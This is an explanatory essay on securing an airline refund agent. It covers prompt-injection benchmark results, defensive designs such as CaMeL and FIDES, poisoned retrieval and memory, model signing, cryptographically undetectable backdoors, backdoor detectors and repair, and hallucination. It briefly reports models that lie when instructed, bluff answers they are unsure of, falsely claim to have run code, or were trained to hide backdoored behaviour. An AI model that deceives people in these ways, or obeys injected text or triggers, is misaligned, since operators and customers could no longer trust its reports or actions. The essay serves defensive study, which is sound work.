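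| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% of attempts, no scenarios |

The coding results show why it matters whether success is counted per attempt or per scenario. Safeguards cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters, but an attacker with 200 attempts still got through in 36 of 40 scenarios. Anthropic describes this attacker as unrealistically strong because it had practised on the test scenarios, while a real attacker would know the target less well and risk detection with every failure. That is fair, but an airline's refund address accepts email from anyone, which would give a patient attacker plenty of practice.

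Anthropic's product includes a filter against misuse for hacking. When it detects possible misuse, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. All the successful coding attacks on Fable 5.1 went through the older model, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The two models' results aren't fully comparable, because the filter determined which requests each one answered. Even so, a filter meant to prevent misuse seems to have exposed the system to other attacks.

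Scores also change as attacks improve, so a low score describes a particular model facing a particular attacker and can quickly go out of date. When Anthropic released Opus 5, The Decoder reported a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September the figure for Opus 5 was 4.8%, on a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. In February, VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts against the earlier Opus 4.6 in a coding environment had all failed. It also reported that in a graphical environment without safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8% on a single attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. Seven months later, coding had become the weak spot and screen use one of the strong ones.

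Comparing companies is even harder because they publish different tests. In June 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic published injection tests for four kinds of agent, OpenAI for one, and Google for none. OpenAI later reported few failures for GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through the chat and more when they came through tools or outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An agent that reads attachments is exposed to attacks through outside content.

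The tool-use part of Gray Swan's benchmark is the most relevant to the refund agent, and attacks there had a 0.0% success rate against Fable 5.1 after 15 attempts. An airline could reasonably find that reassuring, but it should still keep its other controls. Across the whole benchmark, five of 7,124 runs succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who made a thousand attempts would have about even odds of succeeding at least once, assuming every attempt had the same independent chance. Designers therefore have to limit the damage from attacks even if they rarely succeed, as the NCSC advises, and this holds even if its pessimism about a remedy turns out to be wrong.

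### The confused deputy

David C suggests that designers treat prompt injection as a *confused deputy* problem instead of a form of code injection. A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. For example, a compiler might have permission to write to a company's billing file so that it can charge for each use. A user who has no access to that file names it as the destination for the compiler's error messages. The compiler is allowed to write there, so it overwrites the bills.

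Programmers can fix the compiler by making it use the customer's permissions instead of its own whenever it opens a file the customer names. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because no similar fix will stop a model from mistaking one person's text for another's.

This argument is convincing about the model but too pessimistic about the system around it. The fix changed whose permissions applied, without making the compiler any better at spotting tricks, and an airline can do the same for its agent. Human clerks can be confused too, which is one reason for Clark and Wilson's separation of duties.

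David C's own recommendations support the same conclusion. One is that while a model is processing somebody's text, it should have no more privileges than that person. This rule comes from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection in 2022, and it closely resembles Biba's low-water mark policy.

If the airline applied the rule strictly, the refund agent couldn't approve a refund after reading a customer's email, because customers can't approve their own refunds. It could do only what the customer can do, such as look up the customer's bookings, fill in the claim form and submit it. Ordinary software could still pay automatically where the airline's own records establish the claim, for example when they show that the flight was cancelled. The rule gives strong protection, but it prevents the agent from making the judgements that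 the airline wanted to automate.

### Putting the separation outside the model

Less drastic designs let the agent read untrusted text and act, but control how the text can affect its actions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. They share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

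| Pattern | How a refund agent could use it | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list, such as "send the claim form", and never sees the results | Get the wrong item chosen from a list of safe ones |
| Plan then execute | The agent settles its sequence of tool calls before it opens the email | Change what goes into those calls, such as the amount |
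| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each attachment and returns only "yes" or "no" | Get their own attachment misjudged |
| Dual LLM | One model calls tools but never sees the email; another reads the email but has no tools | Control what the second model writes |
| Code then execute | A model writes a program in advance, and ordinary software runs it on the email | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
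| Context minimisation | The agent turns the customer's message into a database query and discards the message before it writes a reply | Influence the query |

Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH Zurich, built a code-then-execute system called CaMeL in 2025. The refund agent's version might look like this:

```
claim   = reader("find the booking reference and the reason", email)
booking = bookings.find(claim.reference, owner = sender)
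covered = reader("is this reason covered? yes or no", claim.reason, rules)
if covered == "yes":
    payments.request(booking.fare, booking.original_card)
```

Here `reader` is a model without access to any tools. Nothing in the email can add a step to the program, look up another customer's booking or send the money to a different card. The program's steps are fixed before the untrusted text arrives, and the booking and card details come from the airline's records. This guarantee is as firm as that of a parameterised query, whose structure is also fixed in advance. Since most refunds follow the same steps, the airline's programmers could write the program themselves.

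Designs like CaMeL also track where each piece of data came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe one such system, FIDES, which they built at Microsoft, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and anything computed from both kinds is untrusted. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a variable name and shows the main model only the name. Before any action with real consequences, ordinary software checks the labels and blocks the action if untrusted data influenced the decision to take it. A second label records who may read the data, so an agent cannot email a confidential file to an outsider.

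Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with OpenAI's GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated workplaces. Without label checks, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against any agent they tested. This result depends partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES, which the team reclassified by hand. The team did not count actions that its policies allowed, or attacks that changed the wording of a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything.

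The protection was expensive. The figures below are the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Simulated workplace | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same checks. A company deciding whether to adopt FIDES would care more about how it compares with an unprotected agent. The simple average of the four task completion rates was about 84% for the unprotected agent and 50% for FIDES.

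Some of that loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing one variable name with another. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, completed 68% of the travel tasks under FIDES, compared with GPT-4o's 41%. Both models are old, and current ones would probably do better. But other tasks failed because the design worked as intended. Several banking tasks required the agent to open a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks are meant to prevent, so a better model won't complete them either.

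Companies can loosen the checks to recover some usefulness, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) recommends that reviewers examine those exceptions most closely. It also warns that tracking protects only the parts of a system it covers, and gives two examples from CaMeL where the coverage is incomplete. With FIDES, an observer who can see which tools an agent calls, and in what order, may still be able to infer something about the confidential data that influenced those calls.

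Another common safeguard is to ask a person to confirm each important action. This suits rare, large payments, but Beurer-Kellner et al. and Costa et al. both warn that people who approve requests all day stop reading them carefully. The airline's staff also need to see the original documents, because the customer's email may have influenced the agent's summary of the claim.

### False claims that contain no instruction

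Suppose a customer attaches a forged doctor's note. The note contains no instructions, only a claim that the customer was in hospital on the day of the flight. A model that separated data from instructions perfectly would read the note as data, apply the airline's rule correctly and still pay. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the general point that hostile data can corrupt an agent's actions, for instance through the values it passes to its tools, even when the agent follows no outside instruction.

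In the refund program above, the forged note affects only the value of `covered`. Costa and colleagues would let a system act on a yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted text, reasoning that a single bit is unlikely to carry an injected instruction. That exception is sensible when an agent is checking whether an email asks for a meeting, but here the bit decides whether to grant the refund, so a forged note could gain its writer up to $500.

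Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept a similar limit in one of their examples, where an agent collects invoices and emails them to the accounts department. An attacker can still disguise a malicious file as an invoice, but could have achieved the same thing by sending a fake invoice. The design reduces prompt injection to ordinary fraud, which is an improvement because companies have long experience of dealing with it. The airline can compare a claim with its own flight records, phone the clinic on a number that did not come from the note, cap automatic payments and investigate a random sample of claims.

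### Poisoned retrieval and memory

A passage in the store of refund rules can affect every claim for which the agent retrieves it, while an email affects only one. An attacker needs to get a passage into the store, word it so that the search software selects it for the right kind of question, and have it lead the model to the answer the attacker wants. Unlike poisoned training data, the passage doesn't change the model's weights, so it is easy to remove once somebody finds it. Until then it may do more damage than an email could, because the agent is supposed to follow the rules it retrieves, and telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text would make the store useless.

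Protection therefore depends mainly on who can write to the store. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider the risk low for a furniture shop's chatbot that searches only internal documents, partly because the shop could trace a planted passage to the employee responsible. They assume that the collection contains no product reviews. The airline could accidentally lose the same protection by adding past claims to the store so that the agent could follow precedent. Text written by customers would then sit beside official policy, and the search software might return either. The airline could restore the protection by keeping the two in separate collections and requiring a named employee to approve each policy change.

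Memory creates a similar problem, because many agents keep notes from one conversation to use in the next. A customer might tell the agent in March that the airline has excused them from providing documents, and the agent might record this as a fact about the account. When the customer emails in June to claim a refund, the agent finds the exemption in its notes, with nothing to show that it came from the customer. A filter that inspects the June email would find nothing wrong.

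The remedy is to store the label with the note. *SPA* (2026) does this for agents that work across many requests. The agent draws up a complete plan before it runs any tool, and saved results keep their integrity and confidentiality labels when a later request uses them. The planning model never sees the saved content. *SPA* also extends AgentDojo with sequences of requests, so that testers can plant an attack in one request and look for the damage in a later one. In the airline's case, the June claim would reach the payment check with the exemption still marked as the customer's statement.

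## Model integrity: whether the model is the one intended

An airline that installs a supplier's model weights can hash the file and compare the result with the hash the supplier published. If the hashes match, the airline has the file the supplier released, but it still doesn't know whether the model will handle refund claims as the supplier's developers intended.

People use *model integrity* to refer to two properties, file integrity and behavioural integrity. File integrity means that nobody has altered the model's files since somebody vouched for them. Behavioural integrity means that the model behaves as its developers intended, including on inputs they never tested.

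### What hashes, signatures and build records establish

Hashes and signatures protect model files the same way they protect datasets. A build record describes how a file was produced. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) says that build records under SLSA, a common standard, cover who ran the build, the instructions and settings, and hashes of the components.

AI companies have begun to use these tools. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that checking the signatures at download is still a manual step. A signature also covers only the files the signer included. A model usually comes with a template, which arranges the operator's instructions and the user's message into a prompt. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the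 weights but not the template, so an attacker can edit the template to change every prompt without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing the whole package and checking the signature when the model runs prevents this.

Compression also makes it harder to verify that a model is the one intended. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that a model fits on a cheaper computer. A third party often does this, and the original developer's signature doesn't cover the compressed file. The third party's signature shows only who made it. A buyer could check that the file came from the original model by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the process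 exactly. By comparison, over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a free operating system, were identical when rebuilt.

Much of this gap comes from poor record-keeping. Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings for four repositories that disclosed most of their inputs, and exactly reproduced seven of eight compressed files on one type of processor. But an exact match shows only that nobody tampered with the weights during compression. If the original weights contain a backdoor, the compressed copy probably will too. An attacker can also design weights that misbehave only after compression.

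Training is harder to verify than compression. A developer can sign a list of training files and sign the finished weights, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds no efficient way to prove cryptographically that training on those files produced those weights.

### Three models that pass or escape the file check

If the supplier trained its model on the false travel forum posts, the agent may pay claims it should refuse even if the model's hashes, signature and build record are all valid.

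Now suppose the airline *fine-tunes* a clean model, which means training it further, on a few thousand of its own refund conversations. The supplier had taught the model not to reveal other customers' bookings, but that safeguard is in the same weights that the airline's training adjusts, and nothing protects it. A small amount of data can be enough to change a model's behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on 450 examples made two models express emotional distress that neither had shown before. Those examples deliberately demonstrated the distress, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary fine-tuning erases a safeguard by accident. The possibility is still reason enough for the airline to have to test the safeguards again. The airline can correctly sign the fine-tuned file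 as its own work, but the supplier's earlier safety tests no longer describe it.

In the third case the airline sends each prompt to the supplier's servers and never receives the weights, so it has no file to hash. The supplier can change the model without changing its name. One product can also use several models, as in Anthropic's coding tests, where a misuse filter passed some requests to an older model. The airline can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. Liu and Tsai also mention hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, which customers could check if suppliers offered it.

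Otherwise, the airline has to look for changes in behaviour, for example by running the same test claims every week. Because the model's answers vary, small changes are hard to see. If an update raised wrongful approvals from 2% to 4%, the airline would need about 1,100 test claims on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

### Routes to a compromised model

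| Route | What the attacker does | Closest conventional attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Uses a stolen password or an insider's access to replace or edit the stored file | Tampering with a program on a company's server |
| Unsafe file format | Hides code in a model file that runs when somebody loads it | Malware in a document or installer |
| Tampered public model | Uploads an altered model, perhaps under a name close to a trusted one | A fake software package |
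| Fine-tuning or an adapter | Trains hidden behaviour into the model or an add-on | A malicious plug-in, but without malicious code |

Exploiting an unsafe file format is an ordinary software attack. Python's pickle format, which many developers have used for models, can run commands when a program opens the file. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this attack as malware and recommends the usual scanners. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only numbers and descriptive labels, so switching to one blocks this attack, but it does not remove a backdoor in the numbers.

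Attacks that use stolen access or fake downloads also begin the way they do in conventional software. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks on model repositories, training infrastructure and software dependencies together as supply-chain threats. Access controls and signatures help against them for the same reasons as in other software.

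An attacker with that access can compromise a model through an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a large model without replacing it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used adapters to give versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a public model from Meta, hidden behaviours such as secret political loyalties. A company that downloads such an adapter can verify the original Llama file, find nothing wrong and still run a compromised system. In *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the attacker alters only a component that analysts insert into a language model to study its internal activity. A malicious plug-in can also compromise a sound program, but a reviewer could in principle read its instructions, whereas an adapter contains only numbers.

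### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that in some settings, under standard cryptographic assumptions, it is infeasible for a buyer to find a backdoor even by inspecting the model's weights.

They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. Write the honestly trained model as h, with the answer +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. A dishonest trainer delivers a different model, h̃, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can make a tiny change to any application x and get a new application x′ with the opposite result:

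> h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues consider testers who can only submit applications and see the answers (*black-box* access), and testers who can also read the weights (*white-box* access).

The black-box construction uses digital signatures and works on any such model:

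1. The trainer creates two keys, a secret one that produces signatures and a public one that checks them.
2. The trainer adds a routine to the model that treats a few unimportant digits of each application, such as the pennies in the loan amount, as a possible signature on the rest.
3. If the signature is invalid, the model answers exactly as h would. If it is valid, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants.

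However many tests the bank runs, it will practically never produce a valid signature by accident. This guarantee requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on that. A white-box tester might notice the signature-checking routine, because the construction doesn't hide it, but still could not find an application that activates it.

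The white-box result is stronger but applies to far fewer models. One version concerns a small network that computes

> h(x) = the sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the numbers in the application. The standard method draws the weights gᵢ at random and trains only the wᵢ. The dishonest trainer draws gᵢ that look random but share a hidden pattern. Adding the secret key to x then shifts every ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ by roughly a whole number plus a half. This moves each cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and so reverses the decision. Detecting the pattern is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and quantum-resistant encryption relies on the same kind of difficulty. The bank can inspect the weights, the training data and the supposedly random numbers without finding anything.

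In this version, the trainer follows the prescribed method on the prescribed data and cheats only in generating the random numbers. A bank that demands proof of correct training must therefore also supply the random numbers or verify where they came from.

None of this shows that any model in use has such a backdoor. The white-box proofs cover networks with a single hidden layer that keeps its random starting weights, while developers of language models train every layer extensively. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training. But they did prove that a trainer can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that the standard kind of further training leaves it unchanged, which gives the signature backdoor a way to survive.

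*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the white-box result to larger networks and to language models. It assumes that the developer passes the finished model through indistinguishability obfuscation, a theoretical way of scrambling a program without changing what it does. Developers don't do this to the models they release.

Unlike these constructions, backdoors planted through poisoned data have triggers that a defender could learn to recognize. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can influence a model only through labelled examples that show which inputs count as triggers. If training on these examples installs the backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with equally many labelled examples could learn the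 rule by running the same procedure. A rule that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fitted the theory.

The airline would struggle to get the examples, since it probably has no triggers to learn from before an attack. Kaneko's proof is also about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

### How well detectors work on language models

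The backdoors that researchers plant in language models leave more traces than the theoretical ones. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) describes a scanner built by Microsoft that exploits one of these traces. The scanner gives a model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. Backdoored models often respond with pieces of the poisoned examples they learned from, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in this output, places each one before ordinary questions, and looks for signs of a backdoor, such as answers that become much more predictable.

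Other teams have used quite different tests. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) looks for changes in the meaning of a model's responses. Sheshadri and colleagues had an AI agent question models with hidden behaviours and then make ten guesses about each model's behaviour.

| Detector | Models tested | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
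| Microsoft's scanner, on backdoors that produce a fixed sentence | 41 backdoored, 13 clean | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Semantic drift | 1 backdoored | 92.5% accuracy in judging responses | None |
| AuditBench agent, using chat alone | 56 with hidden behaviours | Correct guess in 35.5% of runs | Not measured |
| AuditBench agent, with its best extra tool | The same 56 | Correct guess in 58.0% of runs | Not measured |

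Microsoft's scanner also caught five of six models with a harder backdoor, which made them write insecure code. On 12 backdoored versions of Llama 3.1 8B, it found 83%, compared with 77% and 42% for two rival methods. The models tested had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on the largest commercial models. The scanner also needs the weights, so it can't check the airline's hosted model.

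Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in 20 would still have about an even chance of clearing all 13. If someone ran that scanner on 10,000 public models, ten of which had backdoors, it would find about nine of the ten and wrongly flag about 500 clean ones.

Some false alarms point to real weaknesses that nobody planted. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review a research programme that the US intelligence agencies began in 2019 in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*. They found that clean models sometimes learn misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker can exploit much like a trigger.

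The programme also tested detectors on backdoors that don't always work. Its standard language-model test included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams separated those models from clean ones perfectly. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' results varied, and the worst was close to random guessing. In an earlier test with question-answering models, though, detection performance dropped only slightly. An unreliable backdoor could still be useful to a thief. If a trigger fooled the refund agent one time in five, ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

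Detection is even harder when the auditor doesn't know what kind of behaviour to look for. In AuditBench, the best tool helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It helped much less with models trained on demonstrations, and very little when those models had also been trained, with the more effective of two methods, not to confess.

Kane and colleagues try to expose a hidden behaviour by training the model to show it openly. They reason that a model that already has the behaviour will need less training than one that doesn't, so they let training change only a small, random share of the adjustable weights. They tested this on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. Changing 5% of the adjustable weights produced 64% of the effect of changing all of them. For two behaviours that the model wasn't known to have, the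 figure was zero. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but must still suspect a particular behaviour, and Kane and colleagues didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger or suspecting a particular behaviour. The team trains a clean public model to imitate a suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two differ. The imitation has no chance to learn the hidden behaviour, so large differences should occur on prompts near the trigger. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by the size of the difference and scored the rankings on a scale where 1 means that every relevant group came first. The ranking scored 0.91 for a backdoor that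 disabled a model's safeguards, against 0.31 for random order, and 0.40 for one that produced a fixed hostile sentence, against 0.17. The method gives an investigator a list of prompts to examine, but the investigator must still decide whether the model is safe to use.

### Patching a program and repairing a model

A programmer who patches faulty lines can rerun the test that failed. The patch may break something else, but the program's structure gives some idea of where to look.

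Suppose the airline discovers that its agent approves every claim containing the phrase "compassion code seven". The airline has no faulty line of code to fix. The quickest response is to filter incoming emails for the phrase, but a backdoor often responds to more than the exact trigger. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* reports that a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor in the smallest model tested about half the time. A broader filter would catch more variants but also block more emails from honest customers.

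Researchers can sometimes find part of the mechanism inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. Some internal features identified the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch. Finding where a model recognises a trigger therefore does not necessarily show how to stop the behaviour, unlike finding the line of code that causes a bug.

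The supplier could instead train the model further to refuse such claims. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety training does not dependably remove a backdoor, although a specialised method has done better in experiments. Further training can also teach a model to respond only to a more exact trigger. If the tests then passed, the backdoor might be gone, or the testers might no longer have the right phrase. Reese and colleagues regard removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance as an unsolved problem.

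Retraining from scratch without the poisoned data removes the cause, provided the supplier can identify that data, but it is very expensive and produces a new model whose behaviour may differ on any input. Switching to another supplier's model carries the same risk of changed behaviour. Whichever repair the airline chooses, it has to retest ordinary claims and the existing safeguards as well as variants of the trigger. The TrojAI programme scored repairs similarly, weighing the fall in the attack's success against any loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

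### The objection from conventional software

Nobody can fully verify a large conventional program either. Schneider doubted that developers could remove every error. A correctly signed program can contain sabotage by one of its programmers, and a compromised compiler can add a backdoor that doesn't appear in the source code. People can check that Debian's reproducible packages match their source code, but this doesn't establish that the source code is harmless. The signature trick that Goldwasser and colleagues describe would also work in an ordinary login program, and testing would not reveal it.

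The objection is correct about file integrity, which leaves the same question open for AI systems and conventional software. The difference in reproducibility also looks temporary for compressed models, since Liu and Tsai showed that better records would remove much of it.

The difference is larger for behaviour. A reviewer who reads the login program can find the signature check and ask why it is there, even without being able to activate it. Engineers can also examine the most dangerous parts of a conventional system separately. The airline's payment program might have a few hundred lines that enforce the $500 limit, and a team could check all of them, perhaps with a mathematical proof, while leaving the rest of the airline's software unverified. In the airline's model, however, the weights used to decide whether a customer deserves a refund also help to produce the polite closing sentence,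 and nobody can yet isolate the part responsible for refunds and verify it alone.

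## Hallucinated outputs that affect operations

A *hallucination* is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. For example, an airline's refund agent may promise a customer a refund under a rule the airline never had, even when it runs the model its supplier intended, with no backdoor or poisoned data. Hallucinations can cost the airline money without an attacker, so it is an open question whether they belong in a threat model.

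Suppose the agent tells a customer that they can claim a bereavement fare up to 90 days after flying, when the airline accepts such claims only before travel. If the model had no source for the 90 days and made up a plausible figure, the statement is a hallucination. If the airline dropped a 90-day window last month and nobody updated the rules store, the agent accurately repeated an outdated rule. If a fraudster planted the rule in the store, the error results from an attack. If the model has the right rule but states the wrong one because it was instructed to, the statement is a lie. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 follows such instructions more often than Anthropic's other recent models do when it judges the harm to be low.

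The customer can't tell these cases apart, but the airline needs to. It can update a stale rule or delete a planted one, but if the agent hallucinated the rule, the store may contain nothing to correct. An agent can also state a rule correctly and then break it, which is a separate failure.

The line between a hallucination and a lie is not always clear. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which another model, Opus 5, confidently gave an answer it was unsure of, which is closer to bluffing than to an honest mistake.

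*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) also distinguishes *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the prompt, from *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. Adding the airline's rules to the prompt helps with the extrinsic kind, but the agent can still misstate a rule that is in the prompt.

### Why models produce plausible falsehoods

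Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explain hallucination in two parts. The first concerns the *base model*, which is the model after initial training but before developers turn it into an assistant.

Their idea is to compare producing true statements with the simpler task of sorting statements into true and false. Take all the plausible statements on some subject, and let V be the true ones and E the false ones. Build a test in which half the items are true statements drawn from the training text and half are false statements picked at random from E. A base model gives every statement a probability, so it can take this test: count a statement as "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

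> err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the share of the model's own output that is false.
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the model sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "Is It Valid").
- |V|/|E| is the number of true statements divided by the number of false ones. For birthdays it is about 1/364, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.
- δ measures calibration. It is the gap between how often statements above the threshold occur in the model's output and how often they occur in the training text.

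If a model misclassifies 10% of birthday statements and δ is 1%, at least 20 − 0.3 − 1 = 18.7% of the birthday statements it produces will be false.

Doubling err_iiv gives the share of true items that the model rates too low plus the share of false items that it rates too high. Each false statement rated too high has a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so the model produces these statements at least as often as their share of E. The true statements rated too low matter because of calibration. If much of the training text falls below the threshold, a similar share of the model's output must also fall below it, to within δ. True statements below the threshold have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, since there are only |V| true statements and each of these has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest of the output below the threshold is false.

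The bound would not constrain a model with a large δ, but the first stage of training pushes δ towards zero. If the model gave too much or too little weight to the statements above the threshold, rescaling their probabilities would make it fit the training text better.

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from examples, but it can't infer one person's birthday from other people's. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are about someone whose birthday appears only once. The share of items seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new, an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. So about 20% of birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the training text, and a calibrated base model will guess. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) contains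 an early version of this result. The 2025 theorem adds prompts and "I don't know" answers, and subtracts corrections that shrink as the training data grows. With 100 million training examples and perfect calibration, the corrections come to about two percentage points, so the model would get at least 18% of birthday questions wrong.

All of this assumes error-free training text, but real text contains many errors, and models also fail for other reasons. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. A related model that reasons step by step spelled out the word and correctly answered 1.

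Kalai and colleagues reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Their bound covers base models, whereas an airline's refund agent would run on a model with much more training.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

The second part of the explanation is that most benchmarks reward guessing. Developers use them to compare models, and they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while a model that answers "I don't know" has none. Guessing therefore never lowers a model's score, however unlikely the guess is to be right. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't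 know".

They propose changing the scoring. Each question would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect

> p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs nine points. A model that is 60% sure would lose three points on average by answering, so it should decline.

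The right confidence threshold depends on the job. If the refund agent saves the airline $5 of staff time with each correct decision and costs it $500 with each wrong one, it should decide by itself only when its confidence is above 99%.

This account of the incentives is convincing, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing they cause. Developers have other reasons to prefer a model that answers, such as the risk that customers won't pay for one that keeps declining to answer. Giving a model a search tool doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

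### Hallucination rates in 2026

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark that does penalise wrong guesses. Their employer, the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses it to test models' recall in business, law, health, software and other fields. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions the model failed to answer correctly. A rate of 50% therefore means that the model gave wrong answers to half of those questions and declined or partially answered the rest, not that half of all its answers were wrong.

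A second measure, the net score, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also from Artificial Analysis, reports that by December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a revised version of the test, from which the company had removed questions that had become too easy.

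The table combines these results with figures for OpenAI's models, from Artificial Analysis (2026) and from OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, and a figure for Claude Opus 5 from The Decoder.

| Model | Test | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) and Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 4% each |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | About 57%, calculated from its other scores |
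| Claude Opus 5 | AA-Omniscience, earlier version | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (maximum effort) | AA-Omniscience, earlier version | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (maximum effort) | AA-Omniscience, earlier version | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal benchmark | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's internal benchmark | 12.2% |

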